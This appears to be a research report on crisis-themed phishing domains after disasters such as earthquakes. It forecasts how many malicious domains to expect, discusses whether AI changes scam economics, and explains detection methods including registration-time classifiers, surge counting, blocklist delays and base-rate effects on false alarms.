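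Phishing or malware accounted for between 1.8% and 6.1% of pandemic-themed domain names in Lloyd's study for ICANN. There is no good basis for predicting whether AI will raise or lower that share, because honest people use it too. Eight days after the Colombian earthquake, Pulzo's *Ayúdame Colombia* (2026) described a new platform that matched donations with needs on a live map. Global Voices' *Citizens lead relief efforts after major twin quakes in Venezuela* (2026) reports that volunteers were also prominent there. If AI helps a hundred volunteers build relief sites for every scammer it helps, the malicious share falls while the number of scams rises.

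Crisis-themed attacks made up less than 2% of the attacks Microsoft saw each month in early 2020. AI makes phishing easier to write whatever the theme, including fake parcel notices and bank alerts. If it doubled all phishing, the crisis-themed share would stay the same, while if it doubled only crisis-themed attacks, a 2% share would become about 3.9%. The share seems more likely to rise slightly than to fall, because AI makes it quicker to adapt a lure to the news, but the evidence is weak.

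Changes in the number of victims are the least documented. At one large financial organisation, the number of phishing victims roughly doubled in March 2020, mostly through ordinary phishing pages, but no study gives a similar figure for an earthquake or a storm. AI is fairly likely to increase the number of victims, since tailored AI emails drew about twice as many clicks as generic ones in the Braunschweig experiment. The size of the increase is uncertain because how far that result applies to disaster victims is unknown.

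### The case for continuity

Writing lures was never what held scammers back. They can use one good message throughout a disaster, and they can copy it from a real charity, logo included. *¿Cómo evitar estafas al hacer donaciones a las víctimas del terremoto?* (Ojeda, 2026) relays a warning from the security company Kaspersky that fake appeals after the Colombian earthquake can combine real photographs of the damage with a known organisation's name and a payment method that Colombians use every day. Relatives and friends then forward the appeal on WhatsApp, which makes it more credible, and none of these steps requires AI.

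PolySwarm's *When Disaster Strikes, Cybercriminals Follow* (2026) also describes gangs adapting old phishing servers, templates and spam systems to each new event. PolySwarm sells threat intelligence and gives no figures, but Microsoft's pandemic data showed the same pattern. Such a gang gains only a little from faster writing, because the text was a small part of its costs. Cheap domains bought in bulk seem to matter more. Rose and Aaron cite a study in which each dollar off the price of a domain was associated with 49% more malicious registrations. Where registrars let customers automate purchases or account creation, malicious registrations were 401% higher. These are associations, and registrars that allow automation may differ in other ways.

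Public attention limits how much scammers can earn from a surge. Donors have a limited amount to give while a disaster leads the news, so many more appeals would mostly compete for the same money. Stemler and Fetterman found that disaster-themed registrations rose and fell with attention, whereas cryptocurrency-themed ones jumped when Bitcoin passed its old record in March 2024 and stayed high into 2025.

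The Venezuelan earthquake is the best test so far. It came three and a half years after ChatGPT became public, when anyone could have generated relief pages in fluent Spanish for very little money. WhoisXML API still found only 212 domain names in five days, compared with the 119 that BforeAI listed in six days for the Los Angeles fires. SC Media reports that buyers used 28 registrars and that researchers identified no single operator behind the names. If AI had let one gang set up scam sites in bulk, researchers would probably have found a large cluster of names with a common owner, though a careful gang could have spread out its purchases. The comparison is also loose because the two firms used different methods, and neither published a count for a similar earthquake before 2022.

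### The case for a break

Before AI, a gang that wanted to exploit a foreign disaster had to pay for someone to write in the local language, learn which agencies and banks local people use, and answer those who replied. These costs were the same whether the gang found ten victims or ten thousand. Such fixed costs protect people in small disasters, where the likely takings are too low to cover them.

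Suppose a year has 52 disasters that scammers could exploit. Two would bring in $50,000 each, ten $10,000 each, and forty $2,000 each. If a campaign costs $5,000 to prepare, only 12 of the disasters are profitable. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, all 52 are. The number of exploited disasters more than quadruples, but total takings rise only from $200,000 to $280,000. A change like this could devastate a small town but barely show in national statistics, and forecasts based on the largest disasters would miss it.

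AI also reduces the other limits. At the speed measured in Braunschweig, a gang with a few graphics processors could write individual messages to thousands of flooded households within a day. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than professional canvassers in live chats. PolySwarm expects attackers to use AI for multilingual emails, copied charity pages and synthetic images within minutes. PolySwarm is a vendor and gives no data for this, but current models can easily do each of those tasks.

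Language probably protected survivors from foreign gangs but from little else, which weakens the argument about language. Local criminals speak the local language, and they already exploit disasters in smaller countries. After an earthquake on 9 October 2026, people in Panama asked for donations in the name of the provincial governor, according to Newsroom Panama's *Panama Governor's Office Denounces Fraudulent Requests* (2026). The office told the public to ignore such requests by message, phone or email. Foreign gangs can also write in English to donors instead of survivors. Six days after the Venezuelan earthquake, federal and Californian officials were warning Americans about fraudulent appeals, as El Pregonero's *Refuerzan las alertas por estafas relacionadas con las donaciones para Venezuela* (2026) reports.

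AI doesn't remove the need to collect the money, either. In the false appeals Ojeda describes, scammers could request payment through Bre-B, Colombia's instant-payment system, using a short key that stands for a bank account. A foreign gang could use AI to write perfect Spanish and still need someone with a Colombian account.

Overall, domain counts and the timing of a surge are more likely to follow past patterns than to break from them. The case for expecting a change is stronger for messages, phone calls and conversations, where AI saves the most labour. In the same emergency, domain counts and timing could follow past patterns while messages and calls change.

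### A forecast for a magnitude 7.5 earthquake

Suppose that an earthquake of magnitude 7.5 strikes a populated region next year. The closest past case is the Venezuelan one, with 212 themed domains in five days. Applying Lloyd's range for the malicious share gives:

212 × 1.8% ≈ 4

212 × 6.1% ≈ 13

The starting forecast is therefore about 4 to 13 phishing or malware domains. If each domain had the same small, independent probability of being malicious, chance alone would spread the count in about 95% of such earthquakes from 1 to 8 for an average of 4, and from 6 to 20 for an average of 13. Real numbers would vary more because scammers buy domains in batches.

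Kahneman advised trying another reference class. Rose and Aaron's rates for new generic domains of every kind, 10% to 20%, would give 21 to 42 malicious names, about three to five times as many as Lloyd's. Part of the gap arises because Rose and Aaron's data cover a longer period. Lloyd stopped checking each name after about four weeks, but criminals often let a name age for months before using it, because filters are more likely to flag new ones. Security providers did not add 2.32 million of the domains created in 2024 to blocklists until between June and December 2025.

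Cheap domain endings account for much of the rest. Providers had flagged 34.6% of new .top names as malicious, but only 4.9% of new .com names and 4.0% of new .org names. Relief sites often use .org. At the .com and .org rates, the forecast would be 8 to 10 names, which is within the original range. If most names in the next surge have cheap endings, the higher figures are more realistic.

No study measures how AI changes the number of malicious domains, so the next table tries several assumptions.

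| Assumption | All themed domains | Malicious share | Phishing or malware domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past rates hold | 212 | 1.8–6.1% | 4–13 |
| AI doubles malicious names only | 216–225 | 3.5–11.5% | 8–26 |
| AI doubles honest names only | 411–420 | 0.9–3.1% | 4–13 |
| AI doubles both | 424 | 1.8–6.1% | 8–26 |
| AI multiplies malicious names by ten | 246–328 | 15–39% | 38–129 |

The total number of names is a poor measure of crime. Doubling the malicious names raises it by only 2% to 6%, which ordinary variation between earthquakes would hide. If the legitimate names doubled instead, the total would nearly double, and headlines would report a record wave of suspicious domains even though the number of malicious ones had not changed. Counting only malicious names would reveal a tenfold increase, but researchers would need a better baseline to detect a modest AI effect such as a doubling,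 because twice the low estimate is 8, which is still within the range for no effect.

The forecast also covers only part of the fraud. Lloyd's rates leave out fake charities that take donations without stealing passwords. According to Cluley, 110 of the 212 Venezuelan names referred to aid or donations. If, as a made-up illustration, one in ten of those were a false appeal, that would add 11 fraudulent sites, about as many as the whole forecast. Appeals that use a payment key, a QR code or a phone call need no new domain. A gang could also reach twice as many victims through the same 13 pages by sending better messages, without changing the domain count.

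A search of domain names can miss even a simple scam with its own website. After the 2023 earthquake in Morocco, fraudsters asked people to buy relief equipment for the victims, according to Trend Micro's *Cybercriminals exploit the Moroccan tragedy in new scam campaign*. They registered a domain that imitated the French Red Cross and redirected visitors to another that contained the French word for earthquake. Both domains ended in .fr, so a search for English words among generic endings such as .com would have missed them.

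### Is the record a fair sample?

The forecast rests on a single earthquake, and people heard about its domain count partly because the count was striking. Security firms have little reason to report that a disaster produced three new domain names. In an invented example, five of 20 large earthquakes produce 200 themed domain names each and the other 15 produce five each. The true average is about 54, but if firms publish only the five high counts, the published average is 200.

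Stemler and Fetterman's study has a related problem. They kept only major news events with clear opportunities for financially motivated crime, and matched peaks in registrations to events after the fact. Their data can show that surges happen after such events, but not how often a disaster passes without one.

Repeated coverage makes the record look larger than it is. Cluley, SC Media and PolySwarm all describe the same count by WhoisXML API, so their three articles report one measurement. Repeated coverage can also favour the largest number. *Texas Flood Scams Expose Disaster Relief Vulnerabilities, Over 70 Suspicious Domains Registered* (Apostol, 2025) reports that cybercriminals registered more than 70 domains within ten days of the Texas floods. BforeAI's own advisory dated only 13 new registrations to the first week of headlines, and it didn't show that criminals owned all of them.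 If the forecast started from 13 domains instead of 212, it would be at most one malicious domain.

Magnitude is also a crude way to match cases. The Venezuelan earthquakes hit Caracas and the neighbouring coast, where about five million people lived in 2011, according to Global Voices. An earthquake of the same strength under an empty desert would attract few donors or scammers. The number of people affected and the amount of foreign news coverage would probably predict the count better.

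The malicious share comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, which produced more than 300,000 themed names and lasted for years, so its mix of speculators, shops, clinics and criminals may differ from that of a five-day burst. Lloyd's data also end in August 2021, before capable chatbots were public, and the main Ukrainian data end in July 2022. Later cases, such as the Los Angeles fires and the Venezuelan earthquake, have vendor counts but no independently checked malicious share.

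Cantarelli and colleagues describe how to address biased samples by first assembling a large pool of cases and then selecting from it by fixed criteria. A researcher could list every earthquake since 2018 that affected more than, for example, 50,000 people, and search the same domain archive for the same words in the local languages. The list would include earthquakes that produced no matching domains, and it would allow the years before and after ChatGPT's release to be compared on the same scale.

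The Census Bureau survey cited in *Oregon expert warns of scams targeting wildfire relief* avoids this flaw because it asked disaster survivors in general, not only people in disasters that a security firm had chosen. Most had encountered a possible scam, which is good reason to expect scams after most American disasters. The survey doesn't show how many used AI.

### What to look for in the next emergency

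Barracuda estimates that AI was already writing about half of spam in April 2025, so both sides of the argument should expect most lures in the next emergency to show signs of it. Finding AI-written lures would therefore not settle the argument. The two sides differ on who the scammers are, whom they reach and how long they keep going.

| What to observe | Favours continuity | Favours a break |
|---|---|---|
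| Which disasters draw scams | Mostly those with heavy international coverage | Many small ones that barely make foreign news |
| Who runs them | Local fraudsters, and gangs with a history of other themes | Foreign gangs writing to survivors in their own language |
| Variety of messages | Many copies of a few texts | Thousands of different texts with correct local details, all leading to the same accounts |
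| Replies to victims | Short exchanges that soon end in a payment link | Long, fluent conversations with many victims at once |
| Duration | Scams fade with the news | Scams continue for weeks after coverage ends |
| Total phishing in the area | Flat, while themed phishing rises | Rises along with themed phishing |
| Losses among survivors | Similar to past disasters of the same size | Clearly higher, with no matching rise elsewhere |

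Some of these signs are ambiguous on their own. Total phishing could rise because people spend more time online, as it probably did in 2020, and losses could rise because one investment scam took large sums from a few people. Thousands of differently worded messages that lead to the same accounts would be harder to explain without AI, since a human team would rarely bother to write them. Only mail providers, phone companies and banks can see that pattern, and they would need comparable figures from an earlier disaster to show that it is new.

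## How does detection by timing work?

Timing can show that a surge of crisis-themed activity has begun and help identify the fraudulent sites and messages within it. The surge is much easier to detect than the individual scams, because the number of new domain names jumps within a day of a sudden disaster. To find the scams, defenders look for narrower timing signals, such as dozens of similar names bought within seconds. Systems that judge a name when someone buys it catch between 9% and 70% of the malicious ones. The range is wide partly because researchers tested the systems in different ways.

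### Counting names to spot a surge

The simplest method needs only a daily list of new domain names. A program counts the names that contain chosen words, such as a country's name or "earthquake" in several languages. It then compares today's count with the mean of recent days and with their standard deviation, which measures how much the counts usually vary:

z = (today's count − mean of recent days) / standard deviation of recent days

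The program raises an alarm if z is above a threshold, often 3. Suppose the seven days before an earthquake brought 4, 9, 7, 10, 5, 8 and 6 matching names. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 2, so any count above 13 raises an alarm. ABTdomain counted about seven names a day matching "venezuela" before the June 2026 earthquake and 185 the day after it. With the standard deviation from the invented counts, 185 names gives a z of 89, so even a very high threshold would have caught the surge.

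The method is less sensitive on the following day because the recent days now include the spike. The mean rises to about 33 and the standard deviation to about 62, which puts the threshold at 219. A count of 150 would raise no alarm, although it is more than 20 times the usual number. Programs can avoid this by leaving flagged days out of the comparison.

Slow emergencies cause a different failure. If matching names increase by 10% every day, they nearly double each week, but z stays at about 2.3 because the recent days used for comparison rise too. Comparing with a fixed, calm period avoids this. Bitaab and colleagues counted an average of 155 pandemic-related names a day before March 2020 and 7,453 a day in March and April, so almost any baseline from the previous winter would have revealed the surge.

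In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proposed a model that detects busy periods instead of busy days. It assumes that the source of events is always in one of several states, each with its own rate. In a two-state version, the calm state might produce seven matching names a day and the burst state 21. The program gives each state a penalty for how poorly it explains each day's count. It adds a penalty for every switch from calm to burst, but none for switching back. It then finds the sequence of states with the lowest total penalty.

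If counts vary randomly around these rates, a day with r names favours the burst state by r × ln 3 − 14 points. For 30 days of data, a typical penalty for entering the burst state is ln 30, or about 3.4 points. One day with 14 names, which would trip the simpler rule, scores only 1.4 points, so the model does not count it as a burst. Three such days in a row score 4.1 points and count as a burst. The model outputs a start date and an end date, which is useful for an emergency that builds up over weeks.

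Both methods detect a surge, but neither shows which of the 185 Venezuelan names, if any, were scams. The error rate of a live monitor is also unclear. Stemler and Fetterman used rolling bands of this kind at Splunk, but only on past data.

### Judging a name when someone buys it

Criminals lose domains to blocklists and need a steady supply of new ones, so they buy differently from most customers. *Understanding the Domain Registration Behavior of Spammers* tracked changes in the .com zone file for five months and found that spammers bought names in bulk. In *PREDATOR*, Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues (2016) used these buying patterns to build a system that evaluates a domain at registration, before anyone has used it.

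Detection by timing uses a domain's registration record and the names that other customers bought at about the same time. TheDomains' *2 Universities Develop PREDATOR To Find Malicious Domains As Early As Registration* (2016) reports that PREDATOR looks for 22 features, including names bought by the hundred, variations on one name, random-looking names and names with digits. *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches* (Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues, 2025) reports that PREDATOR examines all the names sold by one registrar within a five-minute window, and measures how many there are and how similar they are to each other.

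A learning algorithm uses the features to estimate how suspicious each name is. If someone buys 300 names made of "relief" and a number, the names all look suspicious even while their pages are still empty. A volunteer who buys a single name from the same registrar two minutes later falls in the same time window, which could make an honest name look more suspicious than it should.

According to CircleID's *New Technique Detects and Eliminates Abusive Domains at Time of Registration* (2016), PREDATOR caught 70% of abusive domains and wrongly flagged 0.35% of legitimate ones in a test on 12.8 million .com and .net names. The system's designers suggested using it to decide which names to inspect first. Princeton University's *New tool detects malicious websites before they cause harm* adds that a registrar could hold a suspicious order and investigate before completing it.

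Several European registries, which can see who bought a name when outsiders usually cannot, later built similar systems. *Using Machine Learning to Identify Domain Abuse at Time of Registration* (Robberechts, 2022) lists five assumptions behind the features: malicious buyers reuse registration details, give false contact information, reuse servers, reuse domains and register similar names. None of these depends on the words in the name, so a system built this way doesn't need retraining when a new disaster brings new words.

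The DNS Abuse Institute's *Survey of ML Approaches to Preventing Abuse* (2023) separates systems that detect abuse by timing from those that look for brands or special terms in the domain name. It puts Domain Watch, a British system, in the second group. A list of brands would catch a fake Red Cross site but miss a relief page named after a village few people had heard of before the disaster.

| System and ending | Test | Precision | Recall |
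|---|---|---|---|
| Premadoma, .eu | Testing phase | 84.57% | 66.23% |
| Domain Watch, .uk | Not stated | 60% | Not stated |
| RegCheck, .nl | Historical data | 22% | 48% |
| RegCheck, .nl | Live use, February to June 2023 | 20.4%, by analysts' labels | 9.4%, against Netcraft's reports |

The historical figures for RegCheck come from APNIC's *Assessing the risk of new .nl registrations using RegCheck* (2023). The DNS Abuse Institute gives the same numbers but labels them as live results. SIDN Labs' *Dag van de Domeinnaam* (2023), a presentation by the research team of the Dutch registry SIDN, reports the actual live test. Over five months, RegCheck screened about 372,000 new names and flagged 2,293, or about 15 a day. Netcraft, a security company that reports phishing sites, had listed 488 of the screened names, of which RegCheck had flagged only 46.

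Recall seems to have fallen from 48% to 9.4%, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the two tests used different lists of abuse. Precision was stable at about one in five. That figure depends on the judgement of SIDN's analysts, who labelled 425 of 2,083 flagged names as high-risk. The label does not prove that anyone used a name to commit a crime.

Registries respond to flagged names in different ways. Under SIDN's *Privacy Policy RegCheck* (2025), support staff evaluate flagged names, and the most suspicious cases can trigger an automatic request for proof of identity. The .eu registry, EURid (2025), uses its own early-warning system to suspend potentially abusive names before anyone can exploit them. DNS Belgium has run RegCheck on .be since March 2024, according to JD Supra's *DNS Belgium leverages AI with RegCheck tool*.

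Registrars could check even earlier, since they see the order and the payment. *INFERMAL* (2025) tested whether registrars would warn customers or refuse them by opening accounts and putting borderline domain names into shopping carts. ICANN lets registrars verify a customer's contact details up to 15 days after the sale, the study notes, but a typical phishing campaign would be over long before then.

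All these systems work best against people who buy domain names in bulk or have been caught before. A first-time fraudster who uses a stolen identity to buy one name for a fake relief fund shows few of the signs these systems detect.

### Treating young names as risky

A cruder method uses only the domain's age. The program looks up the creation date. If the domain is younger than a set limit, often 30 days, a mail filter or company network blocks it, delays messages that link to it or shows a warning. The rule needs no training data, and it works the same way on a new scam theme as on an old one.

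How much detection by timing catches depends on how soon criminals use their domains after registering them. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) measured the age of 1,158,280 attack domains when they first appeared on VirusTotal. Only 7.4% appeared within a day of registration and 29.9% within a week. The median age was 60 days, and a tenth of the domains were older than 403 days.

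By that measure, a rule that blocks new domains for a week would miss about 70% of attack domains. Blocking them for two months would catch half, but it would also block a legitimate relief fund set up on the day of an earthquake until most donors had stopped giving. VirusTotal may first see a domain after an attack begins, so the study probably overstates how old domains are when criminals start using them.

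In the Netherlands, only about 15% of the abuse reports that SIDN Labs receives concern domain names under 30 days old, according to APNIC. Many of the older domains are probably hacked sites. Older domains were also common in pandemic phishing, even though its theme was new. Bitaab and colleagues found that 44% of the 198 pandemic-related domains that people reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) from January to April 2020 had existed before 2020. A rule that flags new domains would have missed those, and so would a count of new registrations.

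Pritom and colleagues seem to offer much stronger evidence that a domain's age helps detect scams. They trained a classifier on pandemic-themed websites using features of the domain name and registration record, and it reached 98% accuracy with a false positive rate of 2.7%. Days since registration was by far the most useful feature. Together with days until expiry and days since the last update, it accounted for about 65% of the total feature importance.

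The comparison was too easy, however. The harmless examples came from a list of the 250,000 most popular websites, most of which had probably existed for years. The malicious examples had "covid", "corona" or similar words in their names, so nearly all of them had to be new. A classifier could score well just by labelling new sites malicious, and it would then flag a vaccination centre's new website. To test whether age identifies scams in a crisis, researchers would need to compare scam sites with honest sites registered in the same week.

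A rule based on domain age is more useful for delaying messages than for deciding whether they are phishing. A mail filter can hold messages that link to very new domains until blocklists have had time to catch up, then release them if nothing bad turns up. Pandemic-themed phishing domains took several days on average to reach the blocklists, so a 24-hour hold would often have ended too soon. Holding messages this way would also delay many legitimate ones, since most new domains are harmless.

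### Watching certificates and first lookups

Many new domain names appear in certificate logs before they appear in the daily zone files. A program reads each new certificate as it is logged, extracts the domain names and compares them with a list of words and brands. It outputs each matching name with a time.

Bitaab and colleagues found in one of Google's certificate logs that certificates for pandemic-related names began to increase in February 2020, while registrations rose significantly only from early March. They counted 17,699 new certificates and 467,323 registrations. The numbers differ partly because they watched a single log and partly because many buyers never set up a site. A certificate therefore shows that the owner has done more than buy the name.

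The next trace appears when people start to visit. To find the domain, a visitor's device sends a request to a resolver, a server that looks up addresses. Some resolver operators share records of these requests without identifying who made them. A program can use the records to note when each name first appears and flag names that go from no requests to thousands within hours. This distinguishes a domain in active use from a parked one, but a real relief fund featured on the evening news would produce the same jump.

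Lookups are useful because many criminals wait between registering a domain and using it. A 2011 study by Shuang Hao and others, cited by Lim and colleagues, found that 55% of malicious domains first appeared in spam more than a day after registration. A daily list of new domains arrives in time to warn someone about those, but only the registrar, the registry or a live feed such as a certificate log is fast enough for the other 45%.

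Criminals may abandon a domain name soon after they start using it. Desmet, in *Detecting and preventing domain name abuse in the EU TLD*, cites a finding that 60% of spammers' domains were active for only one day. A monitor that needs a full day of lookup data to judge a domain would often be too late.

### Linking names and messages to one another

Another approach starts from a confirmed scam and looks for related domains. Felegyhazi, Kreibich and Paxson, in *On the Potential of Proactive Domain Blacklisting* (2010), took known malicious domains and searched registration records and zone files for others that seemed to belong to the same owner. Each known domain led to between 3.5 and 15 new ones on average. Nearly 73% of the domains found this way later appeared on blocklists, and outside services later flagged 93% as suspect.

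Privacy rules have since hidden most owners' details, so Cheadle and colleagues, who work at ICANN, rely on timing instead. They used 16.6 million generic names registered in the first three months of 2025. The procedure has several steps:

1. Put names together if they share a registrar and the same nameservers, the servers that answer lookups for a domain.
2. Within each group, sort the names by creation time and join those that are no more than five seconds apart. A chain of such names can last for minutes.
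3. Drop batches with fewer than 10 names, because unrelated customers often buy at the same moment, and those with more than 1,000, which often come from a registrar's own bulk operations.
4. Keep a batch only if its names resemble each other or follow an unusual pattern.

In the fourth step, the team splits each name into overlapping three-character pieces. It scores a pair of names by dividing the number of pieces they share by the number that appear in either. The names "quakehelp1" and "quakehelp2" share seven of nine pieces, so they score 0.78. A batch passes if its first name has an average score of at least 0.3 with the others. Batches of random-looking names can also pass if features such as length or the share of digits differ clearly from those of 500 popular domains.

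One registrar compared a sample of the batches with its customer accounts. Every batch of 10 or more names in the sample belonged to a single customer, so the method is good at finding names with a common owner. But common ownership is weak evidence of crime, because businesses also buy names in bulk, for example to protect a brand. After filtering, batches contained 16% of all new names and 24.2% of the names on phishing lists, so about 2.1% of batched names were reported for phishing, compared with about 1.4% of all new names.

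A batch becomes much more informative once one of its names turns out to be malicious. In one batch of malware domains registered on 2 January 2025, a blocklist listed one name the same day, and blocklists added seven others one to six days later. A defender who blocked the whole batch after the first report would have blocked all seven on the first day.

Across the whole data set, this method would have caught about 23,000 of 102,000 batched malicious names earlier. It would also have flagged 266,000 names that no blocklist had reported. Many of these may be malicious names that the lists missed, but the team did not confirm each one. The team suggests treating the rest of a batch as malicious only if, for example, at least 10% of it is on blocklists.

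The method is also slower in practice than calculated, because ICANN's registration data arrive one to seven days late and the calculation of earlier warnings assumes no delay. ICANN's *Associated Domain Discovery* describes using newly observed lookups to link names faster. An algorithm learns from pairs of names that people have marked as related, using the time between their first appearances, how busy registrations were over periods from one minute to 24 hours, and the similarity of the names. The researchers first remove large shared services, because thousands of unrelated sites can use the same one.

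Mail providers can group messages in much the same way. A program compares the arrival time, sender, link and server of each message, and connects two messages if they arrive close together and share at least one rare feature, such as a link to the same new domain. In a hypothetical example, 400 messages reach a provider within 20 minutes. They come from 60 addresses and their texts all differ, but every link leads to one of three domains bought in the same batch. The provider could hold all 400 messages after confirming a single report about one of those domains.

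The program must also follow each link through its redirects. Of the phishing emails that Oest and colleagues could match to pages, only 3.99% contained the address of the final phishing page. Grouping by the visible link alone would split one campaign into many small ones. As with domains, the program must ignore features that honest senders share, such as a popular mailing service.

### The race against the clock

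An alarm is useful only if it comes before victims reach the phishing site. The average times that Oest and colleagues measured for one financial brand leave little room to raise one.

| Event | Average time after the first victim's visit |
|---|---|
| First visit by someone other than a victim, probably the phisher testing the page | About 1 hour before |
| Anti-phishing services detect the page | 8 hours 44 minutes |
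| Success rate in protected browsers falls to about 44% of its earlier level | 10 hours 44 minutes |
| Success rate in protected browsers falls below 10% | About 16 hours |
| Last victim visits | 21 hours 10 minutes |

The later rows show that blocklists work well once they include a page. The main delay comes before a page is listed, and timing signals from registration or certificates could shorten it. The phisher's test visit gives about an hour's notice, but only to the impersonated company.

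At least 7.42% of the identified victims suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.19 days after their visit to the phishing site. A company that detects a campaign too late to stop the visits can therefore still protect many of the accounts.

Blocklists were slower than this for crisis-themed names, at least when measured from registration, which includes any time a domain sat idle. Bitaab and colleagues found that 110 pandemic-related domains reached the APWG's list an average of 3.6 days after registration, and 72 reached OpenPhish's list after an average of 4.8 days. The shorter delay is about four times as long as an average campaign. The true averages may be longer, because the study's list data ended in April 2020 and missed any domains listed later.

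Lim and colleagues found a median detection delay of 16.3 days for maliciously registered domains, but the mean was 206.4 days because a minority went undetected for a very long time. Half of the domains that imitated the US Postal Service were on a list within 1.4 days, while the median for Microsoft was 440.4 days. Domains that imitate a well-known relief agency might also be detected quickly, but a made-up charity has no brand for anyone to monitor.

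Some blocklists also lag behind others. Once a domain was on the APWG's list, OpenPhish took a median of 4.1 days to add it, and PhishTank took 4.4. A filter that uses only one of the slower lists could miss an entire campaign that was already on another list.

Lim's team counted a domain as maliciously registered if it contained a brand name or a misspelling of one, looked random, or was bought in bulk. They treated the rest as hacked sites. A fake relief page whose domain name was made of ordinary words and bought on its own would therefore be counted as a hacked site, so the 16.3-day figure may describe brand imitations better than invented relief funds.

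Cancelling a domain after detection adds more time. Names that imitated a brand's spelling stayed in the zone file for an average of 23 days after detection, twice as long as phishing domains overall. More recently, DNSRF, a research group that studies the domain name system, found that registrars and registries disabled 13% of malicious domains within 24 hours in September 2024 and 20% in early 2025. Within seven days they had disabled 55%.

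Some of the most damaging campaigns avoid new domains. Of the 15 largest that Oest and colleagues list, seven ran on hacked websites, three on free subdomains (addresses under a hosting company's own name), and five on newly obtained domains. The largest ran on a single hacked site for 259 days and drew more than 145,000 recorded visits from the brand's known customers. A sudden rise in lookups or a group of similar messages might have revealed that campaign.

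## How many false alarms does timing raise?

Most alarms based on timing alone are false, because most people who register a crisis-themed domain during an emergency mean no harm. If 4% of these domains are malicious, a filter that blocks every one is wrong 96 times out of 100. Adding a good second signal raises precision (the share of flagged domains that are malicious) to about 37%, and adding a third of similar quality raises it to 90%. A precision of 37% can justify delaying a site for a day, but hardly taking it offline.

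### Rare events and the base-rate fallacy

People tend to judge an alarm by how accurate the detector is and forget how rare its target is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, for the same reason that most of the jar scanner's alarms were false.

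Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 4% chance means odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is in real cases than in harmless ones. For an alarm, it is recall divided by the false positive rate. The medical test has a likelihood ratio of 99 (99% divided by 1%), which turns prior odds of 1 to 9,999 into posterior odds of about 1 to 101.

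Axelsson applied the rule to software that watches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. A detector that caught every break-in and raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, precision would fall to 2%, and the network's only security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day. Even one in 1,000 was hard to achieve two decades later. Erbacher (2022) reported in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that most machine-learning detectors still raised false alarms on about one harmless event in 100.

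Crisis-themed domains are an easier target, since a base rate of 4% is 2,000 times higher than the one in Axelsson's network.

### Getting from 4% to 90%

Suppose an emergency produces 10,000 new crisis-themed domains and 400 of them (4%) are malicious, close to the share Kawaoka and colleagues found among live pandemic sites. Blocking every new domain would stop all 400 but also block 9,600 harmless ones.

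Now add a second signal, such as a suspicious buying pattern, that catches 70% of the malicious names and flags 5% of the harmless ones:

malicious names flagged = 70% × 400 = 280

harmless names flagged = 5% × 9,600 = 480

precision = 280 / (280 + 480) ≈ 37%

Calculating with odds gives the same answer. The signal's likelihood ratio is 70% / 5% = 14, so the odds rise from 1:24 to 14:24, which is a 37% chance. Across Lloyd's range of 1.8% to 6.1% for the true malicious share, precision would be between 20% and 48%.

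A likelihood ratio of 14 is realistic. In its live test, the Dutch system RegCheck flagged 9.4% of the names that Netcraft reported and about 0.6% of all others, a ratio of about 16. Netcraft's list is incomplete, so the true ratio could be different.

A precision of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The third signal must therefore have a likelihood ratio of:

9 / (14/24) ≈ 15.4

If the third signal also catches 70% of the malicious names that reach it, it can flag no more than about 4.5% of the harmless ones. All three signals together would then flag 196 malicious names and about 22 harmless ones. The other 204 of the 400 malicious names would get through, because each signal misses some of them.

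This calculation also assumes that the third signal adds new information. Domain age would add almost none, because nearly every domain in the group is new, whether or not its owner is honest. A second measure of bulk buying would also add little if the first had already identified the bulk buyers. A confirmed report about a related domain, or a payment account with earlier fraud complaints, would be more useful.

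A single signal would need a likelihood ratio of 216 to reach 90% precision. PREDATOR, which evaluates domains at registration, comes close, with a published detection rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.35%, a ratio of 200. But its designers tested it on .com and .net names in general. After a disaster, many honest people buy similar names around the same time, so its false positive rate would probably rise. If it rose to 5%, precision would fall back to 37%.

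Tests on real phishing pages confirm that a larger share of a detector's alerts are false when phishing is rarer. For *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) collected about 617,000 web pages and built test sets in which 0.05% to 5% of the pages were phishing. They trained several detectors on the pages' addresses and code and set each to catch 90% of the phishing. The best detector's precision was 86% when 5% of pages were phishing, 54% at 1%, and 9% at 0.05%.

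The first two results imply nearly the same likelihood ratio, about 115, so the detector performed equally well in both tests and only the mix of pages differed. With that ratio, its precision would be 99% on a test set that was half phishing. Dalton and colleagues name three earlier phishing detectors whose developers used evenly split test sets.

### What a burst says about one site

Volunteers, speculators and scammers all react to the same news, so a burst strongly suggests that something has happened but is only weak evidence that any one name in it is a scam.

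In an invented example, 100 domain names that mention a country appear on an ordinary day, and four are malicious. The day after an earthquake, 2,600 appear. If scammers and everyone else became 26 times as active, 104 of the names are malicious. The share is still 4%, so the burst has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence against any particular site. If scammers became 50 times as active and everyone else 25 times, 200 are malicious. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and the chance that a given name is malicious rises to 7.7%. The daily count is 2,600 in both cases, so we can't tell from it which one happened.

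Protecting a brand is easier because defenders know who owns it. Kawaoka and colleagues point out that nobody owns a word like "covid", so no owner can say which sites are real. Even official sites can be hard to recognise. *Ambiguity in authenticity of top-level Coronavirus-related domains* (2020) examined 303 sites with names such as coronavirus.mx. According to Kawaoka and colleagues, its authors, Tombs and Fournier-Tombs, could not verify 80% of the sites that presented themselves as government sites.

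A crisis word in the name seems to add little either. Stemler and Fetterman labelled 24.26% of disaster-themed names and 23.10% of all new names as fraudulent. Converting both shares to odds gives the likelihood ratio of a disaster keyword:

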